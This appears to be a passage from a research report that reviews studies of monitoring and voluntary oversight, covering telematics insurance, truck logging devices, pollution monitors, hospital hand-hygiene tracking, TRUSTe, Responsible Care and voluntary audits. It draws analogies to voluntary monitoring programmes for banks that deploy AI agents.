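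The reduction was also measured under one particular kind of reward. The insurer wanted to know how each driver would behave after the device was removed, and six months of good driving could lower the price for years, so drivers had a strong reason to be especially careful for a short time. A programme that paid for careful driving month by month might have a larger or smaller effect. Jin and Vasserman also could not tell how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from being watched.

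In *Discussion of "Buying Data from Consumers"*, Collard-Wexler (2019) responded to an earlier draft of Jin and Vasserman's paper and asked whether studying only drivers who stayed with the insurer was a problem. Their main comparison follows the same people for 18 months, which meant discarding 46% of the data and could affect the estimate of selection. Monitored drivers who got a surcharge or no discount were more sensitive to price at renewal than those who got a discount, so the riskier drivers who finished monitoring may have been more likely to leave. The monitored drivers who remained would then be safer than the full group that finished.

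Collard-Wexler also asked about the 27% who dropped out. If people quit because they had just had an accident, the finishers would look better than they should. But only 13 of the more than 10,000 claims among monitored drivers came within a week of someone dropping out. Jin and Vasserman also found a larger monitoring effect, after adjusting for time monitored, when they included everyone who had started. A subtler bias is still possible, because the drivers who dropped out may have been those who found they couldn't improve.

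The study also has no claims data from before people became customers. It compares the monitoring period with the time after it, and assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without monitoring. They did follow the same trend in later periods, when nobody was monitored, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove that it holds for the first six months.

The paper has not appeared in a journal. According to Jin's September 2022 CV, the *Journal of Political Economy* had asked for revisions, but CitEc's list of Shoshana Vasserman's publications, last updated in July 2026, still shows only the 2021 working paper.

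### Paying by the mile

Some car insurers use a tracking device just to count miles. *Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance* (Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn, 2019) studies MetroMile, a start-up that typically charged $29 a month plus 6 cents a mile. This price attracts people who don't drive much, whether or not they drive well. Driving 300 miles a month costs $47, while driving 1,500 costs $119.

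MetroMile's customers drove less than other people. Berry and colleagues compared them with Californian drivers, using odometer readings from vehicle inspections, and placed the average customer at the 27th percentile for miles driven. Many customers also had small or midsize cars, which tend to have lower death rates than pickups and sport utility vehicles. The percentile may be unreliable, though, because the same preliminary draft gives averages of 25.1 miles a day for MetroMile drivers and 27.7 for all Californian drivers. That difference of only 9% would be surprisingly small for drivers so far down the ranking.

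A second comparison does not depend on that figure. MetroMile had given its device to testers who were still insured by other companies, and some of them later became customers. Those who switched had already been driving less than the other testers, so at least part of the gap was due to selection.

Berry and colleagues found little evidence that testers drove less after they started paying by the mile. This need not conflict with Jin and Vasserman's 30%, which is based on claims rather than miles, because a driver can brake more gently and slow down without making fewer journeys. MetroMile's testers also had a device in the car before they became customers. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that if being tracked had already led the testers to drive less, a comparison that started after the device was installed would miss the change. They also note that such early adopters may have been unusual.

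Per-mile insurance could still cause the unravelling that the programme Jin and Vasserman studied did not. Low-mileage drivers can see from their odometers that they would save money by leaving ordinary insurance. In Berry and colleagues' simulation, unravelling becomes plausible once people consider per-mile policies as good as ordinary ones. So far, unfamiliarity and reluctance to switch have held it back. Deployers of AI agents might find usage-based prices similarly easy to judge, since a bank knows roughly how many customers its agent serves even if it doesn't know how often the agent is wrong. The banks that joined would then be those with small deployments, whose agents aren't necessarily reliable.

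### A tracking contract that attracted riskier drivers

Monitoring can also attract people who look riskier than average. *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Muermann and Straka, 2011) compared two groups of customers at a European insurer: those who chose a pay-as-you-drive contract with a GPS device, and 1,987 randomly chosen customers who had kept an ordinary policy.

| | Pay-as-you-drive | Ordinary policy |
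|---|---|---|
| Average age | 49 | 55 |
| Living in a city | 44% | 21% |
| Average engine power (horsepower) | 117 | 102 |
| Average premium multiplier from claims record | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The last row comes from a national scheme that raises the price of liability insurance for drivers who make claims, so a higher number means a worse record. Men were also more likely to choose the contract. Many city drivers joined even though a kilometre on urban roads raised the price more than one on a motorway or country road.

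The terms of the contract probably explain much of this. The device could call for help after a crash and help trace a stolen car, which would appeal to owners of powerful cars in cities. The insurer had agreed to look only at the distance driven on each type of road. An independent company held the rest of the data, including speeds and times of day, so fast drivers had no reason to avoid the device. In the model with five banks, this would be a programme with an attractive reward and almost no penalty for risk.

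A programme for AI deployers could have the same design. If it helped banks investigate incidents and required them to report only how many conversations their agents handled, it might appeal most to banks that expected trouble. Those banks would be useful members, but their conversation counts would be little help in judging whether their agents were giving wrong answers.

Muermann and Straka showed that the pay-as-you-drive contract attracted people with traits that insurers associate with risk. They did not report whether these customers went on to have more accidents than customers with ordinary policies, and their comparison does not show that these customers drove worse than people of the same age with the same kind of car in the same kind of place.

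### What drivers know about their own risk

Drivers can sort themselves by hidden risk only if they know, or at least act on, something the insurer can't see. Muermann and Straka could test this directly because the independent company gave them the data the insurer had agreed not to use. They matched three months of recordings from early 2009 with 1,849 insurance contracts.

Among people who drove the same total distance, those who made 100 more trips in the three months were about 2 percentage points more likely to have their claims record downgraded over the following year. The average likelihood was 7.6%. Muermann and Straka suggest that pulling out, parking and looking for a space are especially demanding parts of a journey. Drivers who made 100 more trips were also about 3 points more likely to buy full cover for damage to their own car, as the standard theory of adverse selection predicts.

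For liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people, the pattern reversed. The same 100 extra trips were associated with a 2-point lower chance of choosing the higher limit, €15 million instead of €10 million, and drivers who broke speed limits by more were also less likely to choose it. Muermann and Straka attribute this to the kind of caution that Hemenway described, which may matter more when a claim could run into millions. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, and speeding did not predict a downgrade. They could measure speeding only against national limits, so they missed drivers who exceeded only a lower local limit.

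These opposing tendencies can hide each other. The usual test for private information is whether people with more cover have more accidents than others who look the same to the insurer. For damage to drivers' own cars, Muermann and Straka found no such link, although the trip data showed that hidden differences affected both cover and risk. Similarly, if members and non-members of a monitoring programme had equal risk, that wouldn't show that deployers joined at random. Some careful deployers might have joined because they had good logs, and some careless ones for legal protection.

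Results from ordinary car insurance also differ between countries. Robinson and colleagues found advantageous selection among American drivers. They note that French and Israeli studies had linked more cover to higher risk, while a German study found little or no link. According to Muermann and Straka, the Israeli study found the link only among experienced drivers. This may be because beginners have not yet learned how risky they are. If so, deployers new to AI agents may also be poor at sorting themselves by risk.

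The American and European monitoring studies, on the other hand, don't necessarily contradict each other. Jin and Vasserman compared drivers who looked alike to the insurer, whereas Muermann and Straka's table compares everyone who joined with everyone who didn't. Safer drivers can be more likely to join within every group while the members as a whole are riskier, as in this invented example:

| | Claims per 1,000 members | Claims per 1,000 non-members |
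|---|---|---|
| City drivers | 60 | 70 |
| Country drivers | 30 | 40 |
| All drivers | 54 | 46 |

Members are safer than non-members in both places, but 80% of members live in the city and only 20% of non-members do, so members look worse overall. The same could happen with AI if banks whose agents can move money were keener to join than firms with simple document tools. A regulator that looked only at the totals might conclude that the programme had attracted careless deployers, when it had attracted the more careful operators of riskier systems.

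## Does being watched change behaviour, and does the change last?

Jin and Vasserman's volunteers became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them, but people who agree to monitoring may be unusually willing to change. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who is monitored. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a year-long randomised experiment that an insurance company ran with a major Asian car-rental firm. Drivers drove less harshly while the device was recording, and those who were normally riskier tended to change more.

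### Why tracked driving is hard to score

This is encouraging for road safety, but it is a problem for an insurer that monitors a driver for a few months and then sets a price for years. In an example with three invented drivers, the insurer wants to give a discount to those who usually make 4 or fewer harsh manoeuvres per 100 miles and a surcharge to those who usually make 12 or more.

| | Usual rate | Rate while tracked | Tracked rate plus 3 |
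|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Driver B | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Driver C | 12 | 7 | 10 |

If the insurer uses the raw recordings, it treats A and B correctly, but C avoids the surcharge by driving well enough while being tracked. Suppose the insurer knows that tracking lowers the rate by 3 on average, so it adds 3 back to everyone's recorded rate. C still avoids the surcharge, and now A loses a discount. The correction makes things worse because the size of the change depends on what the insurer is trying to measure.

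According to *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, an insurer that overlooks this correlation can misclassify drivers more than twice as often, even if it knows that tracking changes how people drive. It would then do better with the traditional method of classifying customers by their profiles.

Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot study first, to learn how the change varies with usual driving. In the invented example, a pilot would show that a driver's usual rate is twice the tracked rate minus 2, which gives the right answer for all three. Real drivers' rates would scatter around any such rule. A rule based on randomly chosen drivers might also fit volunteers badly if volunteers respond to tracking differently.

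The correlation also affects how much a voluntary programme can achieve. Tracking driver C prevents five harsh manoeuvres per 100 miles but tracking driver A prevents only one, so a programme that attracts people like A misses most of the possible improvement. This is consistent with Jin and Vasserman's warning that drivers who refuse monitoring may be less able to change, because those drivers aren't always risky and may find it hard to adapt for other reasons.

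### Habit and rebound

When the tracking stopped, most drivers in the experiment kept part of their improvement, which Lee and colleagues attribute to habit. Others rebounded and drove more riskily, which Lee and colleagues call a crowd-out effect. The usual explanation for crowding out is that outside pressure replaces people's own reasons for taking care, so they have less reason to be careful once it ends.

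Both after-effects complicate any study that uses members' later conduct to estimate how they would have behaved without the programme. Suppose a driver usually makes 10 harsh manoeuvres per 100 miles but only 6 while tracked, so tracking prevents 4. If habit keeps the driver at 8 after tracking ends, comparing the two periods gives an estimate of only 2 prevented. If the driver rebounds to 12, the estimate is 6. Jin and Vasserman's method could err in either direction, although they found no clear sign that drivers had learned lasting habits.

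Other research on drivers has mostly found that improvements fade. Tong, Lloyd and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence for the British transport department in *Provision of telematics research*. They describe an "installation effect", in which driving seems to improve when the device is installed, but in longer studies drivers tend to return to their old habits. The studies of commercial fleets they reviewed found that telematics reduced accidents by 0 to 30%, with perhaps the most reliable evidence pointing to 20%. But the changes in behaviour tended not to last once the feedback and incentives stopped.

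*Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from a 2011 field experiment that offered about 150 young drivers money for keeping to the speed limit. Speeding fell modestly, then rose again when the payments ended. The habits that Lee and colleagues found may fade too, and a year-long experiment leaves limited time to see whether they do after the tracking stops.

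### Six months of hard braking

While monitoring continues, improvements can last for at least several months. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, followed people who joined a monitoring programme at a major American insurer for up to 26 weeks. The monitoring device beeped whenever a driver braked hard. A good record could permanently lower the driver's premium, and a bad one could not raise it. Drivers reduced their hard braking by 21% over six months. Most of the improvement came in the first six weeks, and it lasted for the rest of the monitoring period.

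Their mileage stayed at about 27 miles a day. Soleymanian and colleagues suggest that drivers find it easier to brake gently than to give up journeys or travel another way. The device also gave immediate feedback on braking, so drivers could learn from each mistake.

The study had no randomised control group and no recordings of customers who declined, so it cannot show how much of the 21% improvement was due to monitoring. Some of the joiners might have improved anyway, for example because they were young and gaining experience or were getting used to a new car. There are also no recordings from before people joined, so the study would miss any improvement that happened as soon as drivers plugged in the device. The recordings end when the device comes out, so the study cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

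Dropouts also make it harder to measure improvement. About 35% of participants left before the six months were up, many of them in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer had updated their discounts. Those who left at that point had been driving worse than those who stayed. Average hard braking among everyone still in the programme fell from 5.5 times a day in the first week to under 3 in the last. But when Soleymanian and colleagues compared each driver only with that driver's own first week, the fall was about 0.6 a day. An insurer that published the simple averages would have exaggerated the improvement at least fourfold.

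The 21% figure is also uncertain. A fall of 0.6 is 21% only if the starting average was about 2.9, but the paper reports first-week averages of about 4 to 5.5 for most groups. The evidence that drivers braked more gently over time is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

### Three years of hand-washing

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, a longer study by Staats, Dai and colleagues, examined 71 hospital units that gave staff radio badges to record when they used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. The study covered more than 5,200 staff in 42 hospitals over up to three and a half years, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*.

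UCLA Anderson Review reports that staff use of the dispensers rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed a day once the badges went live, while workers without badges did not change their habits. This makes it less likely that another change in the hospitals at the time, such as a hygiene campaign, caused the rise. Usage kept growing until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above the level before the badges. The researchers calculated that at that rate the whole gain would take ten years to disappear, but this projects the decline far beyond the period they observed.

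Some units stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers, and usage fell below its pre-badge level. UCLA Anderson Review gives the drop as 35 uses a day to 28.4, but it also gives 28.4 as the starting figure for the whole study, so one of the two may be an error. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up*, Dai suggests that fear of punishment had crowded out the staff's own motivation, but acknowledges that the team had no data on the psychology involved. A simpler possibility is that managers in the units that gave up the badges had already lost interest in hygiene, in which case hand-washing might have declined even if staff had kept wearing them.

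Units that already had good hand hygiene gained more from monitoring than units with poor hygiene. Lee and colleagues found the reverse for drivers. The hospital result would make a voluntary programme that attracts careful participants seem more worthwhile. The results possibly differ because a hospital unit depends on its managers. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* reports that managers received each person's compliance rate and could discuss it with staff or deal with individual problems. Managers who already cared about hygiene may have done this more often. The researchers could not check this because they used data from Proventix, which sold the system, and did not visit the hospitals.

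### When nobody uses the data

Monitoring may do little if nobody looks at the results. Cevolini and colleagues describe a study in which researchers put recording devices in the cars of 85 newly licensed teenagers near Washington, DC, and gave parents a website showing how their children drove. After 24 weeks the teenagers' driving had not changed significantly, and their parents had rarely visited the site. Tong and colleagues conclude from their review that telematics can influence young drivers when parents get involved, though they found no sufficiently robust evidence that it reduces young drivers' accidents.

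Adults can ignore feedback too. Cevolini and colleagues analysed a car insurance policy whose phone app scored every journey but offered no financial reward for good driving. In half of the weekly records, the customer had spent 12 seconds or less in the app. Customers who used the app more tended to improve, though this varied between groups of drivers. But people who open the app may already want to drive better, so this correlation has the same selection problem as a comparison of members with non-members.

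Drivers seem to improve more when they can save more money. Soleymanian and colleagues compared four American states with "no-fault" insurance, where each insurer pays for its own customers' injuries whoever caused the crash, with eleven states with the ordinary system. Monthly premiums averaged $131 in the no-fault states and $102 in the others, so the same percentage discount was worth more in the no-fault states. Drivers' safety scores started at about 62 in both groups and improved by an average of 5.7 points in the no-fault states and 4.6 in the others. The states may differ in other ways that affect driving, but the result fits the 2011 experiment, in which young drivers sped up again once the payments for slowing down stopped.

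### Fewer hours, faster driving

Rewards and penalties can also push people towards bad conduct that the device doesn't record. The United States limits lorry drivers' working hours to prevent crashes caused by tiredness. On 18 December 2017, it began requiring nearly all lorry drivers to log those hours electronically, because paper logbooks were easy to falsify. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the Department of Transportation had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

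*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Because the devices were compulsory, safer drivers could not sort themselves into the monitored group. The researchers compared small haulage firms, which had mostly waited for the deadline, with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier and so had little to change.

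As intended, the rule reduced violations of the limits on working hours by 43% at firms with a single lorry. But these firms also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen.

Scott and colleagues call this shift from one kind of violation to another "offence displacement", a term from criminology. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, their earlier article in MH&L News, explains the likely motive. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they deliver, so a driver who can no longer work illegal extra hours can make up some of the lost income by driving faster. Drivers who ran their own lorries committed an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, while the figure for large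 firms rose by only 6.5%.

The finding on crashes is less certain than the one on hours. Scott and colleagues adjusted for freight volume and the number of registered firms, but neither shows exactly how many miles small firms drove. Even so, evaluating the rule only by working hours would have made it look like a clear success without showing whether the roads were any safer.

Inspectors also still found some drivers breaking the rules on hours. Among drivers with their own lorries, the share of inspections that found an intentional violation fell from 10.6% before the rule to 8.0% after it took effect, and to 6.0% once the authorities began enforcing it strictly in April 2018. The share then levelled off. The researchers suggest that roadside inspections are rare enough for some drivers to risk a violation, even with a device that is hard to falsify.

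### Clean air one day in six

American air-pollution monitoring shows how people behave when they know in advance which days will be monitored. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of monitors to judge whether counties meet legal limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and dust. Many of these monitors take a sample only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000. The EPA publishes the sampling calendar before the year begins.

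Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare pollution on the one day in six when monitors ran with pollution on the other five. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was on average 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. The difference is small, about the same as between weekdays and weekends, but several checks suggest that the monitoring schedule caused it. Sites that sampled every day showed no such pattern. Neither did more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule but with no legal limit to enforce.

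Zou also looked at 490 sites where the EPA's one-day-in-six monitoring ended. The gap in pollution between monitoring days and other days then closed, mainly because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. This suggests that monitoring had reduced pollution on one day in six and had little effect on the other five.

The gap was largest where a bad reading would have had the worst consequences. It exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when pollution had been well below it. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so local governments have a strong interest in low readings. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. Large gaps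 were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These factories typically use only about 60% of their capacity, so they have room to move production between days, whereas many power stations run around the clock.

Choosing the days at random might not solve the problem, because workers have to collect and analyse the filters, and Zou doubts that a schedule drawn up in advance would stay secret from local polluters. More frequent sampling looks more promising, and continuous monitoring leaves no unmonitored days to exploit. At sites that took samples every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them.

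Even continuous monitoring can be unreliable if the people being monitored can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a pollution monitor in Jersey City that officials may have turned off deliberately during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. It took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Tong and colleagues point out that drivers who use a phone app for their insurance can likewise turn it on only for careful journeys, or let it record while somebody else is driving.

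## When companies volunteer for oversight, are they the better ones?

Companies that accept voluntary oversight may be a better guide to how AI deployers behave than drivers are, because AI deployers are also organisations. The evidence is mixed. Websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than other sites, and chemical firms that joined an industry safety programme polluted more than similar firms outside it. But British companies that kept an audit after it became optional got better credit ratings, and American facilities that reported their own violations of environmental law later complied with it better.

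### A privacy seal that attracted bad websites

TRUSTe was the best-known website certifier of the 2000s. Sites that paid its fee and met its privacy rules could display its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most visited sites on the web.

Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software visited each site and gave every sign-up form a different email address to measure how much junk mail each form produced. It installed any programs the site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. The table shows the results for TRUSTe and for a rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine.

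| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a customer who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

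Certified sites might have done badly only because they were more complicated and so had more ways to fail. Edelman checked this by looking only at sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe tested for different things, however. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal information, but a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 emails a week. Edelman's result shows that the seal was a poor guide to what customers cared about, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe's members were breaking its rules.

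TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding after Edelman published an early version. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. This could be true even if Edelman was right. He compared sites at one point in time, so he couldn't see how members had behaved before they applied. If 8% of them had been untrustworthy before applying and TRUSTe had reduced this to 5.4%, that would have been a real improvement, but its members would still have looked worse than other sites.

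TRUSTe's seal seems to have attracted worse sites over time. Edelman found old lists of TRUSTe's members and checked SiteAdvisor's later ratings of the same sites. SiteAdvisor rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 1.8% of those from January 2000 and 3.4% of those from January 2006. The last figure is probably below 5.4% because these lists aren't limited to the most visited sites. The comparison assumes that sites rated untrustworthy later had been untrustworthy all along.

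Edelman's explanation is that reputable companies founded TRUSTe, hoping to avoid government regulation of privacy, and that more dubious sites later benefited from the good reputation those companies had given it. This could continue for years if customers were slow to learn what the seal had come to mean, whereas the sceptical buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models would have recognised the change immediately.

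### Dirtier firms in Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had a reputation problem in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, its main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required all members to adopt it. Firms could avoid the programme by staying out of the association.

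Outsiders could check little of what Responsible Care required of its members. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The codes required a continuing effort to reduce waste but didn't say by how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

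King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the EPA requires both to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

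Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to specialise more in chemicals. They also polluted more, both because they were more likely to work in dirty parts of the industry and because their plants were dirtier than others of the same size and type. King and Lenox had predicted both patterns. A company as large as Du Pont suffers a big share of the damage when the industry's reputation falls, so it may join even if others contribute nothing. A dirty firm can use membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident it can argue that it was following accepted practice.

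Membership did not seem to make firms cleaner. Members' emissions, relative to those of similar plants, improved more slowly than non-members' did. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. They are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed that improvement.

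The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme changed non-members too, and the gap between them and members cannot be split neatly into selection and monitoring effects.

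Members may also have looked dirtier by comparison than they were. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did.

### Did membership make pollution worse?

Dirty firms may find it unusually hard to clean up, or unusually easy because they have not yet made the cheap improvements. Either would distort a comparison of how fast members and non-members improved. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes.

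An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow's plant in New Jersey, Dow may join Responsible Care, since it has to clean up that plant anyway. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Comparing plants like this one with similar plants outside the programme should show what membership does. The researchers also used firms' membership in the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

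Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 to see how membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, affected pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of those cuts. One possible reason, which King and Lenox had suggested earlier, is moral hazard, where firms make less effort once membership protects them from outside pressure.

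The estimate depends on the assumption that improving one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another owned by the same firm. If Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would no longer be a valid test. The exact percentage may be unreliable, but both studies are evidence against the idea that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution.

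The programme may have worked better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants over the same years and reached a more favourable conclusion. A monitoring scheme can improve one kind of conduct without improving another, so an evaluation that measures only one outcome may miss some of the scheme's benefits.

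### What outside certification added

From 2005, the trade association required members to get certified by a third party, which should have made it harder to join in name only. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used this change to compare members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions.

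Certification did not clearly reduce accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no statistically significant average effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, these two studies offer little evidence that outside certification transformed the programme.

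They don't explain why certification made so little difference. One possibility is that the original codes set standards for how firms managed pollution but set no limit on emissions. A certifier can confirm that a plant has a waste-reduction programme even if the plant gets no cleaner. An auditor who checks only whether a bank has a policy for supervising its AI agent could make the same mistake.

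The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, we can't tell whether the programme caused the reduction.

### Companies that kept an optional audit

In financial auditing, volunteering appears to have been a good sign. In 2004, Britain raised the annual turnover below which a private company could skip an audit from £1 million to £5.6 million. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, Lennox and Pittman studied companies that had previously been required to have one. Lennox summarises the results for Singapore's accountants in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*. Of 5,139 small companies, 3,440 (67%) kept their audit in the first year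 and the other 1,699 dropped it.

The companies that kept the audit got better credit ratings. They had been audited in both years, so lenders had no more assurance about their accounts than before, but the companies were now choosing to be audited. Their ratings improved even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. This is good evidence that the choice itself worked as a signal.

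Ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit, but this is harder to interpret because the fall combines two effects. Dropping the audit sent a bad signal, and it also made the companies' accounts less reliable because no auditor was checking them.

The two groups already behaved differently when audits were compulsory. In 2003, the companies that would later drop the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, a quarter less than the £5,680 paid by those that would keep it. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for company size and audit firm. Lennox concludes that the companies that later dropped the audit had been buying as little auditing as they could. The selection effect was therefore visible before companies could opt out, which is rarely possible in a scheme that starts out voluntary.

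A credit rating is only a prediction, though. The results show that raters considered the companies that volunteered safer, but not that those companies later repaid more of their debts. The results also don't show that audits made companies better run. Some companies may have kept the audit only because they needed to borrow.

Two-thirds of these companies volunteered, a much larger share than in the car-insurance programmes or Cyber Essentials. One likely reason is that they all started with an audit, so dropping it was a visible change that a lender could ask about. An AI deployer that never joins a new monitoring programme attracts much less attention than one that leaves a programme that everybody used to belong to.

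Lennox uses the results to argue that compulsory audits have a hidden drawback, because they prevent good companies from standing out. He also gives the main argument for compulsory audits, which is that lenders and investors benefit from audits they don't pay for, so companies left to choose for themselves may buy too few. Even if opting out revealed just as much about AI deployers, a regulator would still need a way to monitor the ones that opted out.

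### Firms that reported their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, the EPA asks firms to look for and report their own violations of environmental law. A firm that promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another gets a reduced penalty or none. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it won't recommend criminal prosecution. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or that resemble other recent ones at the same facility. Nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007).

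Fear of getting caught seems to have been an important motive. Toffel and Short cite their own earlier finding that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. These firms aren't obviously the best in their industries. The Audit Policy resembles the offer of legal protection in the five-bank model, since such protection is worth most to those with something to hide.

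Firms may still hold back their worst violations. Some of the violations they disclosed were failures to fill in reports or label hazardous materials, but others were more serious, such as failing to install legally required pollution controls. Toffel and Short mention a suggestion by Pfaff and Sanchirico that firms don't disclose significant violations because the policy is a "bad deal" for them.

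Disclosure nevertheless seems to have predicted better conduct. In the final version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these firms less, which the researchers think the improvement justified.

Inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations, so compliance could look better than it is. The improvement in environmental performance is more reassuring on this point. In a 2008 draft, Toffel and Short measured performance by counting abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and found that these became less common.

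That draft also found that the improvement was concentrated among facilities with good compliance records, while those with poor records showed no evidence of polluting less after they disclosed a violation. The abstract of the final version doesn't repeat this distinction, so it is best treated as tentative. If it is right, a regulator would be wrong to relax its scrutiny of every firm that discloses a violation, because the firms with poor records most need watching. The hand-washing study found a similar pattern among hospital units.

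### Members that wanted recognition

Joining a scheme may also have little to do with performance. Performance Track was another EPA programme, for facilities that promised to go beyond legal requirements, and the agency advertised lower priority for inspections as a benefit. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who studied the programme, suggest that members may have differed from other facilities more in their wish for recognition than in their environmental performance.

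A small change to the five-bank model illustrates this. Suppose that only deployers 2 and 4 care about publicity, and that no deployer would join without that motive. The two members and the three non-members then have the same average risk of 3. Members differ from non-members in their interest in publicity, but membership doesn't indicate how safe they are. A bank's press release about joining an AI monitoring scheme may therefore be better evidence of its interest in publicity than of its agents' safety.

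### What separates the good schemes from the bad

Whether a program attracts better or worse companies depends largely on how much a poor performer gains by joining. TRUSTe's seal was most valuable to sites that customers had reason to distrust, and Responsible Care gave heavily polluting firms some protection from criticism. A company with messy accounts gains less from an audit because the auditor may expose the problems.

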